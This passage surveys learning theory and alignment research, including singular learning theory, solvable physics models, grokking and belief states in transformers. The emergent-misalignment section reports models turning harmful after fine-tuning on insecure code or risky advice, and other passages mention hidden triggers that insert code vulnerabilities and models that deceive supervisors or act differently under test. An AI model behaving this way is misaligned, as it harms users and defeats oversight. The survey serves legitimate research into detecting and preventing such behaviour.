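In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether the geometry of the loss agrees with what interpretability researchers find by intervention. They studied Pythia-1B, whose 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately. The model's task was to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. Exact algorithms for this task are well known, so the researchers could check what the model was keeping track of.

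First they identified a circuit without using any geometry. They assigned roles to 26 components by switching components off, restoring them and tracing their effects. Some of these 26 store a record of the open brackets. Removing that record cut the model's accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size left it at about 60%, which was good evidence that the circuit was real.

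They then measured the geometry around all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. Their main measure was the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which adds up how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in a component's weights. They compared this trace with the component's causal effect, measured by how much the predictions changed when they switched the component off.

For each component, Ji and colleagues correlated the changes in the Fisher trace between successive checkpoints with the changes in causal effect, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation across components was 0.51, and 97% of the correlations were positive. A second batch of inputs gave a similar result.

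However, much of this agreement comes from a trend that all the components share. When Ji and colleagues replaced a component's own causal effect with the median effect across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. When they used the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. A component's own history did add something in 82% of cases, but the Fisher trace mostly reflected change in the model as a whole. The correlation was only slightly higher inside the circuit (0.56) than outside it (0.49).

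Ji and colleagues got much better results from a simpler measurement, in which they scaled a component's output up or down very slightly and measured the effect on the predictions. Changes in this quantity had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in causal effect, and once they controlled for it, the Fisher trace added almost nothing. The comparison is a little unfair, because scaling an output slightly is a mild version of switching it off.

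### What the theory adds beyond Fisher information

The Fisher matrix describes only the quadratic part of the loss, so it belongs to ordinary statistics. Singular learning theory should add most where the loss is flatter than a quadratic. To separate the two, Ji and colleagues worked out what the LLC estimate would be if the loss were exactly quadratic. For a component whose Fisher matrix has eigenvalues $\mu_i$, it is

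$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i}$$

where $r$ is the typical size of the displacements and $\tau$ is the factor written $n\beta$ earlier. A direction contributes almost 1/2 if its curvature is much larger than $1/(\tau r^2)$, and almost nothing if it is much smaller. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions that the data constrain. Apart from the factor of one half, it is the effective number of parameters that David MacKay defined in 1992.

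The quadratic formula was nearly exact for displacements small enough to preserve the model's predictions. At $\tau r^2 = 10^4$, the first correction made up only 0.032% of the estimate, and it followed a trend common to all the components and did not indicate what any of them did. At larger values of $\tau r^2$, the count was more specific to each component than the Fisher trace, and its changes had a correlation with changes in causal effect of 0.47 outside the circuit but only 0.09 within it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components became more important by responding more strongly in directions that the data had already constrained, which does not change the count.

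Tests on pairs of components supported the theory slightly more. Terms beyond the Fisher matrix correlated at about 0.15 with the extra effect of switching off two circuit components together, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. The correlation was weak, but it held on three independent batches.

The study covers one model and one artificial task. On the artificial strings, LLC estimates from the final checkpoint ranked components in much the same order as their causal effects, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Both figures also depended on how the researchers scaled the weights, and with another scaling they were 0.86 and 0.56. The exact LLC doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but an estimate made with displacements of a fixed size does.

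### The fault in the sampler

The most worrying finding is that SGLD, the standard method for estimating the LLC, can move too far from the trained network for its estimate to make sense. Ji and colleagues ran it with the reference software's settings on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints. At the smaller of two step sizes, it moved a typical weight by about three times that weight's normal size. No run ended with the model's predictions intact. The estimated LLC was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, although the true LLC cannot be negative.

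The noise was responsible. Each step adds noise whose variance equals the step size, so 160 steps of size $10^{-5}$ give a standard deviation of 0.04 per weight. That is large compared with the weights of Pythia-1B, and the loss gradient and the pull towards the starting point were far too weak to counteract it. Strengthening the pull did not help, because keeping the sampler close enough required a strength $\gamma$ of about 700,000, at which point the pull overwhelmed the loss and the samples no longer carried information about the loss. Ji and colleagues concluded that researchers must define the permitted region explicitly and keep the samples inside it.

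This weakens the argument that LLC curves must be meaningful because they change when the network learns. In the same study, estimates from runs that strayed far from the trained weights still correlated with how well the model represented the distance to the last open bracket (0.46 after adjustment). So an estimate can follow learning without measuring the local geometry. The changes between adjacent checkpoints had almost no correlation (0.02), which suggests that the estimates mostly followed a slow trend. These results do not discredit every published estimate, since some tests, such as those on deep linear networks, compared the sampler with known answers.

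Susceptibilities also rely on SGLD, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of its settings on them is poorly understood. The problem matters less for the reward-model result, because the retrained model's bias can be measured however the researchers arrived at the weights. But if the sampler was inaccurate there too, the theory would be a poor explanation of why the method worked.

### Criticisms and replies

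In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Joar Skalse argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. Besides the charge of circularity, he objected that its results concern what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, when many learning methods find the right answer. In his view, the puzzle is why networks do so well with limited data. That depends on whether the functions they favour happen to suit the real world, which a low learning coefficient does not ensure.

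Skalse's criticism seems right about the theory as a general explanation. But alignment researchers can use the theory more narrowly, to compare particular solutions and find data that favour one of them. The parentheses experiment did this without explaining why either rule should be natural for a network. It is a real reply to Skalse, but it rests on a single toy task in which half of the intervention worked in an unexpected way.

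The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob has questioned the emphasis on exact singularities. Real datasets are finite and noisy, and a small disturbance usually gives a perfectly flat direction a slight curve. For example, the loss $w^4$ has a learning coefficient of 1/4, and adding $0.0001\,w^2$ raises it to 1/2. The new term matters only where the loss is below about $10^{-8}$, so a researcher working with larger differences in loss would see no change. The exact coefficient can therefore depend on details too small to affect training.

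Defenders can answer that the estimator measures the geometry at a scale the user chooses, so it would still give about 1/4 in this example. Physicists likewise use theories of infinite systems to describe finite ones. The reply is reasonable, but it means an estimate has little meaning unless the researcher also states the scale. The measurements on Pythia-1B support Vaintrob's concern. The curvatures ranged continuously from large to small, with no gap between constrained and free directions, so the count never levelled off. It grew by a factor of about 16 between $\tau r^2 = 10^4$ and $10^6$.

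Critics on the forum LessWrong have also complained that supporters talk too loosely about phase transitions. In the theory, a phase transition is a switch in the posterior as the number of samples grows. In many experiments, the term means only that a network changed quickly during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* distinguishes the two, but its phases depend partly on a cut-off, since it counts a policy as belonging to a phase when it comes within 15% of the maximum distance from an ideal description. Barez and colleagues also mention that in some controlled experiments, many attention heads changed gradually and only their combined effect looked sudden.

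A related complaint, which was fair for several years, is that the theory has no route to practical use. As late as January 2026, Wang and Murfet wrote that the connection between the quantities they controlled and safety properties needed further study. The reward model is a partial answer, because the method reduced length bias, a real nuisance, at a realistic scale. However, the method's target consisted of ordinary benchmark losses and did not involve the LLC. Statisticians have calculated how posterior averages respond to the weight of a single example since at least 1996, and machine-learning researchers know closely related quantities as influence functions. Singular learning theory helps justify the estimator, but someone who had never heard of singularities might have been able to do the same experiment.

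### Control over toy models and over deployed ones

Patterning, a method for turning a desired change in a network into weights on its training data, passes the first question of the test, because researchers have shown that it can work. The LLC curves have so far added a description of training and, in the gridworld, a qualitative prediction. The evidence on the second question is thinner. Patterning beat a rule based on length, but Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a conventional influence function, a comparison that would show whether the theory improves on older statistics. When Ji and colleagues compared the LLC with simpler measurements, the simpler ones explained most of the agreement.

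The parentheses experiment is directly relevant to predicting generalisation because it changed what models did on inputs that their training data left open. But the networks were tiny, the two solutions were already known, and the experimenters could check the outcome with a short list of test strings. The reward model experiment studied a realistic part of a developer's training process, but the bias was already well known, and the reported gains are in benchmark accuracy, not in the behaviour of a chatbot trained with the reward model. No experiment has used the theory to find or prevent a misaligned tendency in a deployed model. To do that for a tendency nobody has seen yet, researchers would need a way to estimate susceptibilities for a solution without first training an example of it.

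## Statistical-physics models of how networks learn

Singular learning theory describes the loss around one trained network. Physicists usually work at a coarser level, much as they predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They don't expect to understand a network with billions of weights by solving for each weight, so they replace it with a family of simpler networks whose equations they can solve, and they average over whatever is random, such as the starting weights and the choice of training examples. Then they follow a few summary quantities, called order parameters, that describe the state of the whole system. The order parameter of a magnet, for example, is the average alignment of its atoms, which is zero while the metal is hot and rises once it cools below a certain temperature.

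Averaging loses little information about a typical large system. A million coin tosses nearly always give between 49.8% and 50.2% heads, so the average describes almost every run. But an average contains little information about the exceptions, so the method is better suited to predicting generalisation than to bounding rare failures.

### Two models with exact solutions

As Simon and colleagues recount, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a deep linear network with two matrices can separately learn several independent patterns in its training data. Each pattern links a direction in the input to a direction in the output with some strength $s$. The solution by Saxe and colleagues assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights already line up with the patterns.

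Let $a$ be the strength the network has learned so far for one pattern. It is the product of one weight from each layer, and if the two weights start out equal, gradient descent in very small steps gives

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. Learning is slow while $a$ is small, speeds up, and slows again as $a$ approaches $s$. Starting from $a_0$, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

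$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, a pattern of strength 4 reaches half its final value at $1.04\tau$, and a pattern of strength 1 does so at $3.45\tau$. The ratio of these times approaches 4 as the starting value shrinks. At $2\tau$, the network has learned over 99.9% of the stronger pattern and about 5% of the weaker one.

A researcher can measure $s$ from the data and use it to predict these curves before training begins. The order of learning could matter for alignment, because a network may learn a strong but misleading pattern long before a weaker one that the developer cares about. However, nobody has listed the patterns in a language model's training data, let alone measured their strengths.

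Another solvable model does have an abrupt threshold. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. In the teacher-student version, a teacher with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a student of the same design tries to recover the weights from the labels. Every weight is either +1 or −1. The order parameter in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* is the overlap $R$, the share of weights on which student and teacher agree minus the share on which they differ. The student's error rate on new inputs is

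$$\varepsilon(R) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R$$

which is 50% at $R=0$, 33% at $R=0.5$ and zero at $R=1$.

A simple count shows where the threshold comes from. With $N$ weights, about $e^{Nh(R)}$ students have overlap $R$, where

$$h(R) = -\tfrac{1+R}{2}\ln\tfrac{1+R}{2}-\tfrac{1-R}{2}\ln\tfrac{1-R}{2}$$

Each of them labels a random example correctly with probability $1-\varepsilon(R)$. After $\alpha N$ examples, the average number that have made no mistake is therefore about

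$$\exp\Big(N\big[h(R)+\alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon(R))\big]\Big)$$

The bracket balances the number of students against their errors, much as the free energy in singular learning theory balances volume against loss. When $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.448, the bracket is negative for every $R$ below 1, so in a large system only the teacher's own weights remain.

This count puts the threshold too high because a few unusual training sets leave a huge number of students that fit the data, which inflates the average. Physicists find what happens for a typical training set with the replica method, which works with several copies of the system at once. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives a threshold of about 1.245 examples per weight. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) give 1.249 in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, and they proved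 the formula behind it. Exponentially many students fit the data below the threshold, but just above it only the teacher does, and the best achievable error drops abruptly to zero.

Physicists had predicted this jump decades before the proof. The training data can determine the answer with fewer examples than any known efficient algorithm needs to find it. The best efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues knew of needs about 1.493 examples per weight, and they conjectured that no efficient algorithm does better. A developer could face the same difficulty if the data single out the intended behaviour but training fails to reach it. The jump depends on the weights being binary. When Barbier and colleagues let the weights vary continuously, with some of them zero, the error fell smoothly.

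### Networks of infinite width

Realistic networks have nonlinear units, but theorists can often make such networks tractable by letting the number of units in each layer go to infinity, so that sums over units behave like averages. The result depends on how strongly the network scales down its output as it gets wider.

If the scaling factor is one over the square root of the width, each weight barely moves during training, although the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Theorists call this the lazy regime. The output is then a linear function of the changes in the weights, and the neural tangent kernel governs training:

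$$K(x,x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_i}$$

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the kernel measures how similarly the outputs for two examples, $x$ and $x'$, respond to a tiny update of the parameters. If it is large, training on $x$ also changes the output for $x'$.

In the lazy regime the kernel stays fixed, so theorists can calculate what the network will learn. They split the target function into modes, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that says how readily the network learns it. In a simple limit that Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, describe, the learned fraction of a mode after $n$ examples is

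$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2/n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data. If $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.01, the network learns 99% of a mode with eigenvalue 1, half of one with eigenvalue 0.01, and 1% of one with eigenvalue 0.0001. The theory assumes away any change in the network's internal features, however, which is what interpretability researchers want to explain. It also tends to overestimate how much data a real network needs.

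If the scaling factor is one over the width, the weights have to move much further, and the network does learn features. Mean-field theory describes this regime by following the distribution of all the units, treating each one as if it responded only to the average effect of the others. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment that shows the difference in a finite network, where a student network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a teacher network with three. The student's units grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions when the output multiplier was small, but hardly moved when it was large, even though the loss fell.

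Mean-field theory assumes that no individual unit is important. This could be a serious limitation for alignment, since a hidden trigger might depend on a few components that contribute negligibly to the average.

The theory has still produced a useful method. It specifies how the learning rate and starting weights should change with width, so developers can tune them on small models and reuse the settings on large ones. This lets developers predict which settings will work before starting an expensive training run. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. The method mainly makes training cheaper, which helps developers build capable models whether or not those models are aligned.

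### Renormalisation and the search for features

Renormalisation is a way to remove fine detail from a description step by step while preserving large-scale behaviour. Take a row of small magnets, each pointing up or down, in which neighbours prefer to align with strength $K$. A physicist can sum over both positions of every second magnet and so remove it from the equations. The magnets that remain again form a row, with a new strength $K'$ given by

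$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2$$

Starting from $K=1$, three steps give 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. The surviving magnets, originally eight places apart, hardly influence each other. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks under repeated steps and relevant if it grows. Most microscopic details of a material are irrelevant, so very different materials can behave alike on large scales.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), Greenspan, Berman and colleagues want to define the features of neural networks in this way. Several of them work at Principles of Intelligence, including Dmitry Vaintrob, who has questioned singular learning theory's emphasis on exact singularities. They start from the problem that users of sparse-coding tools choose the size of the dictionary, which affects how finely it divides features, and the network may not make its own distinctions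 at that level of detail. For example, a small dictionary may have a single feature for scientists, while a larger one splits it into Einstein, Turing and others.

In their proposal, a researcher first chooses a behaviour to preserve and an acceptable error. The procedure then removes fine detail and keeps the variables that still affect that behaviour. These are the features at that scale, so a variable can be a feature for one purpose and noise for another. Greenspan and colleagues also want a bound on the effect of everything the procedure discards. If $c$ stands for the retained features, $d$ and $d'$ for any two versions of the discarded detail, and $X$ for the behaviour, the ideal guarantee is

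$$|X(c,d)-X(c,d')| \le \epsilon$$

If $X$ measured whether a model inserts vulnerabilities into code, such a bound would rule out a trigger hidden in the discarded detail. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the proposal is not "merely a reframing", because existing tools cannot bound what they miss. They are right that the goal is different, but they have not yet derived such a bound for a trained language model. They leave for future work both a toy model for studying the idea and a general tool for applying it. A rare trigger might well be one of the "dangerously irrelevant" features they warn about, which shrink as detail disappears but still affect the outcome.

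Researchers have applied renormalisation to much simpler networks. Howard and colleagues removed the modes that a very wide network cannot learn from its data and worked out how this changes the equations for the remaining modes. In the simplest case, the removed modes just act like extra noise. Howard and colleagues also pointed out that earlier work linking renormalisation to Bayesian inference had not yet predicted how well a network generalises.

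Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, extended the calculation to weakly nonlinear networks whose data follow a power law. They could determine which corrections to the infinite-width theory matter as the dataset grows, and derived corrections to its learning curves. But they say the field lacks "a precise, let alone a canonical, notion of what defines 'scale'". Scale in a magnet is distance, but in a language model it might be the length of a passage, the eigenvalue of a mode, or something else. Renormalising a language model remains mostly an analogy until researchers have a good reason to choose one of these definitions.

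In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) at least tried a related method on a language model. The method calculates a trained network's tangent kernel and examines its leading directions. Lin also applied it to a network that had learned addition modulo 29, in which 20 + 15 makes 6. Researchers already knew that this network solves the task with waves of different frequencies. Lin found two blocks of 56 directions that matched these waves almost perfectly, scoring 27.5 and 26.5 out of 28, compared with about 1.8 for random directions. One block already matched at the start of training, so a researcher could perhaps have predicted that the network would use waves.

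Lin also studied Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model. The kernel's directions matched grammatical features such as parts of speech better than principal component analysis of the activations did with the same budget. This is a fair comparison with a simple alternative, but grammar is very different from deception. Greenspan and colleagues cite the result as progress towards their programme, but Lin did not remove detail scale by scale or bound what the method misses. The fixed-kernel theory also doesn't strictly apply, because these networks are outside the lazy regime.

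### Grokking and sudden gains in ability

Strictly, a phase transition exists only in an infinitely large system. A finite network can have a steep learning curve for other reasons. The linear network, for example, learns each pattern along a steep curve but follows the same smooth equation throughout. The choice of score can also create an apparent jump. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, and a test requires ten correct tokens in a row. If the errors are independent, the score stays below 3% until the chance per token reaches 70%, then climbs to 35% as that chance reaches 90%. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that many apparently sudden abilities of language models are partly artefacts of this kind.

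Physicists have better evidence for a transition in grokking, where generalisation comes long after memorisation. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) derived an abrupt transition for an idealised limit, then tested for it in networks trained on finite datasets. As the researchers reduced the width from 2,800 units to 700, the network entered a phase in which it learns features, and showed the delayed generalisation typical of grokking. The theory predicted this transition, but only for a two-layer network with width as the control variable. The paper treats the link to grokking in general as a conjecture.

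Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied a test from the physics of materials to networks learning modular addition, treating the modulus as the system's size. Near a real transition, curves for systems of different sizes should cross at nearly the same point, and the change should sharpen as the system grows. The curves did cross, and by the usual reading of their statistic, a transition was about 4,400 times better supported than a smooth change. They could not determine whether the transition was abrupt or continuous. Their test makes "phase transition" a claim that an experiment could refute, but it doesn't predict when a new network will grok.

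*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* is more useful for that because it identifies a quantity researchers can change, the overall size of the weights, and measures by intervention how it affects the length of the delay. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tries to forecast when a network will grok from how evenly its internal variation is spread across directions. The forecast explains about half of the differences between runs, with a median error of 21%. For an individual run, the 95% range is about 6,000 steps either way. The researchers fitted the formula only to runs that grokked, so it estimates when a network will generalise but not whether it will.

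*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) measures time relative to the epoch at which grokking happened. On this timescale, a measure of how changes spread through the gradients falls from about 1.12 to 0.92, crossing 1 near the transition. It stayed above 1 in networks that never grokked, which suggests that the crossing is related to grokking. But the epoch of grokking is known only afterward, so the result describes the transition without predicting it.

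These papers all study small networks on simple tasks, mostly modular arithmetic. None of them predicted a sudden gain in a frontier model's abilities. A developer would probably want to know which ability will appear as well as when, but in the grokking experiments the researchers set the ability in advance by choosing the task.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have also applied ideas from physics to a safety problem called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model trained to write insecure code could become harmful in unrelated conversations. Edward Turner and colleagues then reproduced the effect with a very small addition to a model's weights, and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. In August 2025 Arnold and Lörch used order parameters to locate the onset of the change during fine-tuning. This is useful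 for monitoring, but it does not predict how many harmful examples will cause the change.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the transition is as regular as it seemed. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular checkpoints they asked it eight harmless questions, fifty times each, and had another model judge the answers.

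The model quickly became misaligned during training on risky data, then recovered after only 40 safe examples and stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky data could misalign the model again. A physicist might have described the original result as hysteresis, in which the state of a system, such as a magnet, depends on its history, but much of the result came from the difference in answer length.

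They also looked for one of Turner's signs of a transition, a sudden turn in the direction the added weights move, and saw one around step 200 of the first risky phase. It did not recur in the later phases, even though the safe data had changed the model's behaviour very quickly. The study used one model and mainly one dataset, so it cannot rule out sharp transitions in general. But it shows that a turn in the weights is an unreliable warning of misalignment, and that researchers should check for simple differences in the data before they claim a phase transition.

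Kernel theory might offer a better test. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to the lazy regime, in which the tangent kernel determines how training on one example affects the model's answer to another. If that holds for fine-tuning on insecure code, a researcher could calculate beforehand whether the training will shift the model's answers to harmless questions. None of the experiments described above did this. A successful forecast would be progress on predicting generalisation, especially if it were more accurate than a forecast based on a simple measure of how similar the examples are.

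### Basic science and the hard parts of alignment

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of learning is worth having before anyone knows all its uses. Engineers built steam engines before thermodynamics existed, and the science that followed explained far more than engines. The Simons Collaboration presents its work similarly. For safety, Simon and colleagues hope that theory will identify the variables regulators need to describe large models and test assumptions behind interpretability, such as the assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations. They argue that even if AI systems come to do most of the research, people will need a theory they can understand in order to oversee those systems.

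The connection to alignment is plausible, since unsafe behaviour in a new setting can result from what AISI's *Learning Theory* calls "learning failure". Critics can reply that the solvable models leave out what makes frontier models hard to align. The perceptron learns from random inputs and a teacher with the same design. Linear networks have no nonlinear units, and lazy networks have fixed features. None of these models processes text about its own training, pursues a goal over many steps or behaves differently when an input looks like a test. Simon and colleagues concede that theorists have no general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its parameters and its data. They compare their theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and place their own work furthest from psychology.

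Proponents of solvable models argue that physicists use simple cases such as the hydrogen atom to build intuition about much broader classes of system, and that partial theories of learning already help practitioners. This is a good reason to fund the research as science, but a weaker reason to count it as alignment research, because nobody yet knows which properties of a solvable network carry over to a model that can deceive its supervisors. Experimenters could start to find out by planting a known bad tendency in a mid-sized language model and asking theorists to forecast, before training, how much data it will take for the tendency to appear.

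## Computational mechanics and belief states inside transformers

Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies what an observer must remember about a process's past to predict its future as well as possible. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), the field developed from methods for finding chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids. Language models also make predictions, so researchers at the non-profit Simplex use the theory to calculate what a network should contain before they look inside it.

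### What a predictor has to remember

Computational mechanics groups histories into one causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, since an observer predicting the future doesn't need to know which of them occurred. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) showed that the model built from causal states is the smallest one that predicts accurately.

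Most of the work on neural networks uses hidden Markov processes. Such a process has a hidden state that changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and it emits a visible symbol at each step. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and they contain all the information in the past symbols that helps predict future ones.

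Mess3 is a process with three hidden states. In the version Simplex used first, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits A, B or C. The letter that matches its state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) has probability 0.85, and the other two have probability 0.075 each.

An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first letter is A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose the next letter is B. The observer first allows for a possible move, then multiplies each probability by that state's chance of emitting B, and finally divides by the total, 0.163:

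| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible move | 0.7725 | 0.1138 | 0.1138 |
| Multiplied by the chance of B | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 |
| Belief after A, then B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

In general, let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entries give the probability of moving from one state to another and emitting the symbol $x$. With $\eta$ for the old belief, as a row of probabilities, and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, the new belief is

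$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

We can draw a belief about three states as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The three letters produce three copies, each containing three smaller ones, and so on, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. Predicting Mess3 is harder than generating it, because the process has only three states but its observer can have infinitely many beliefs.

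### The fractal in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer on ten-letter sequences from Mess3. The network was trained only to predict the next letter, without access to the hidden states. At each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers used linear regression to find the weighted sums of this network's 64 numbers that best matched the three probabilities of the correct belief. The plotted sums formed the fractal.

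Anyone who knows the rules of Mess3 can calculate where each sequence belongs in the triangle before training a network, so this counts as a prediction made in advance. The prediction could have failed. For example, a network that used only the last two letters would have produced at most nine points. The researchers fitted the linear map afterwards, but it has 195 adjustable numbers, and there are 88,572 sequences of up to ten letters. The map still worked on the rest of the data when they fitted it to a fifth, and every point collapsed to the centre when they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences.

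A network that predicts almost perfectly must contain the information in the belief state, but it need not store that information in a form that a linear map can read. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves another of their tasks perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Near-perfect prediction therefore does not guarantee the result, so the tendency of trained networks to store beliefs linearly is a real discovery, and the theory does not yet explain it.

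The Mess3 fit also doesn't show whether the network represents beliefs or only next-letter predictions. In this process, each is a linear function of the other, so a network that stored only its predictions would pass the same test. Shai and colleagues addressed this with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the theoretical distances well ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), while differences in the next-bit prediction explained them much less well (0.31). But the researchers found this geometry only when they combined the activations of all the layers, which gave the regression many more inputs.

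A good fit doesn't show that the network uses the beliefs, either. Barez and colleagues urge the same caution about any study that decodes information from activations. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network performs Bayesian updates, so later researchers had to examine the mechanism and intervene on it.

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), Matthew Farrugia-Roberts of Oxford independently replicated the basic result. He trained 16 transformers on the same process for ten times as long as the original experiment. The error in their decoded beliefs fell smoothly, along with the error in their predictions. He trained one more network for 100 million steps, and its decoded beliefs eventually became slightly less accurate before seeming to level off. He suggests that a finite transformer can't represent the exact beliefs and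 settles on an approximation. If he is right, the theory describes an ideal that real networks only approximate, even on a toy problem.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found the same geometry in trained recurrent networks as in trained transformers, but not in untrained networks. Some of the processes they trained the networks on would need infinitely many hidden states in an ordinary hidden Markov model, but can be described with only a few numbers using the mathematics of quantum theory. The trained networks' activations matched this compact description, although nothing in the networks was physically quantum.

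### How attention approximates the updates

Bayesian updating is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before. An attention head, however, adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a head can do under this restriction. It can start from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and add a separate correction for each token, ignoring how the tokens interact. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states in Mess3, the correction from a token $n$ places back is multiplied by

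$$(1-3x)^n$$

With $x = 0.15$, the factors for the three preceding tokens are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The attention weights in a trained one-layer transformer followed this pattern closely.

Separate corrections cannot be exactly right. In the worked example, B on its own would have given state 2 a probability of 0.85, but after an A it gave only 0.59. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the attention head produces a different fractal from the correct one, as their formula predicts, and that the MLP after it bends this into nearly the right shape. They did not work out in detail how the MLP does this. The formula was most accurate when the letters gave fairly weak evidence about the hidden state.

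The formula also implies that one attention head should not be enough when $x$ is greater than 1/3. In that case $1-3x$ is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign as one goes back through the text, but attention weights cannot be negative. Transformers with a single head did learn an incomplete geometry and predicted worse, while those with two heads recovered the pattern. The theory connects a property of the data to a particular part of the network, which a linear fit to the final layer could not do.

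### Several processes at once

Text depends on many things at once, such as the topic, the grammar and who is speaking. If each of five independent processes has three hidden states, there are $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and a belief about all of them takes 242 numbers. But if the processes stay independent given what the observer has seen, the observer can track each one separately with two numbers, or ten in all, and multiply the probabilities to get the probability of any combination.

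In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns a separate belief about each process or one joint belief about all of them. They combined the outputs of five processes into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked which part came from which process. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. In theory, separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions by this measure, and a joint belief would need 135. The parts of the activations devoted to different processes were also nearly at right angles to each other. Larger networks with enough room for the joint belief still kept the beliefs separate.

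The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are random, so the beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training. With a lot of noise, they used more dimensions later. This tendency to keep the parts separate, even when doing so is less accurate, is encouraging for interpretability because it suggests that researchers might be able to study a network one part at a time.

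Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the idea to processes that respond to each other, which they call agents. Most of the team is based outside Simplex, but two members also worked on the five-process paper. A linear map recovered the beliefs about each of two agents with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, so the network was using the beliefs. This steering did not work for every pair of agents they tried, and merging some of the symbols could destroy the separation.

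Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any two sequences produced together can be described as the behaviour of two interacting agents, so finding such a description is not by itself evidence that two agents exist. The description is informative only if it is more compact than the alternatives.

### Large language models

Language models can learn a pattern from a prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argued that this follows from training on text from many sources, because a good predictor has to infer which source the text comes from. If so, a language model might form belief states about a hidden Markov process that it first encounters in a prompt.

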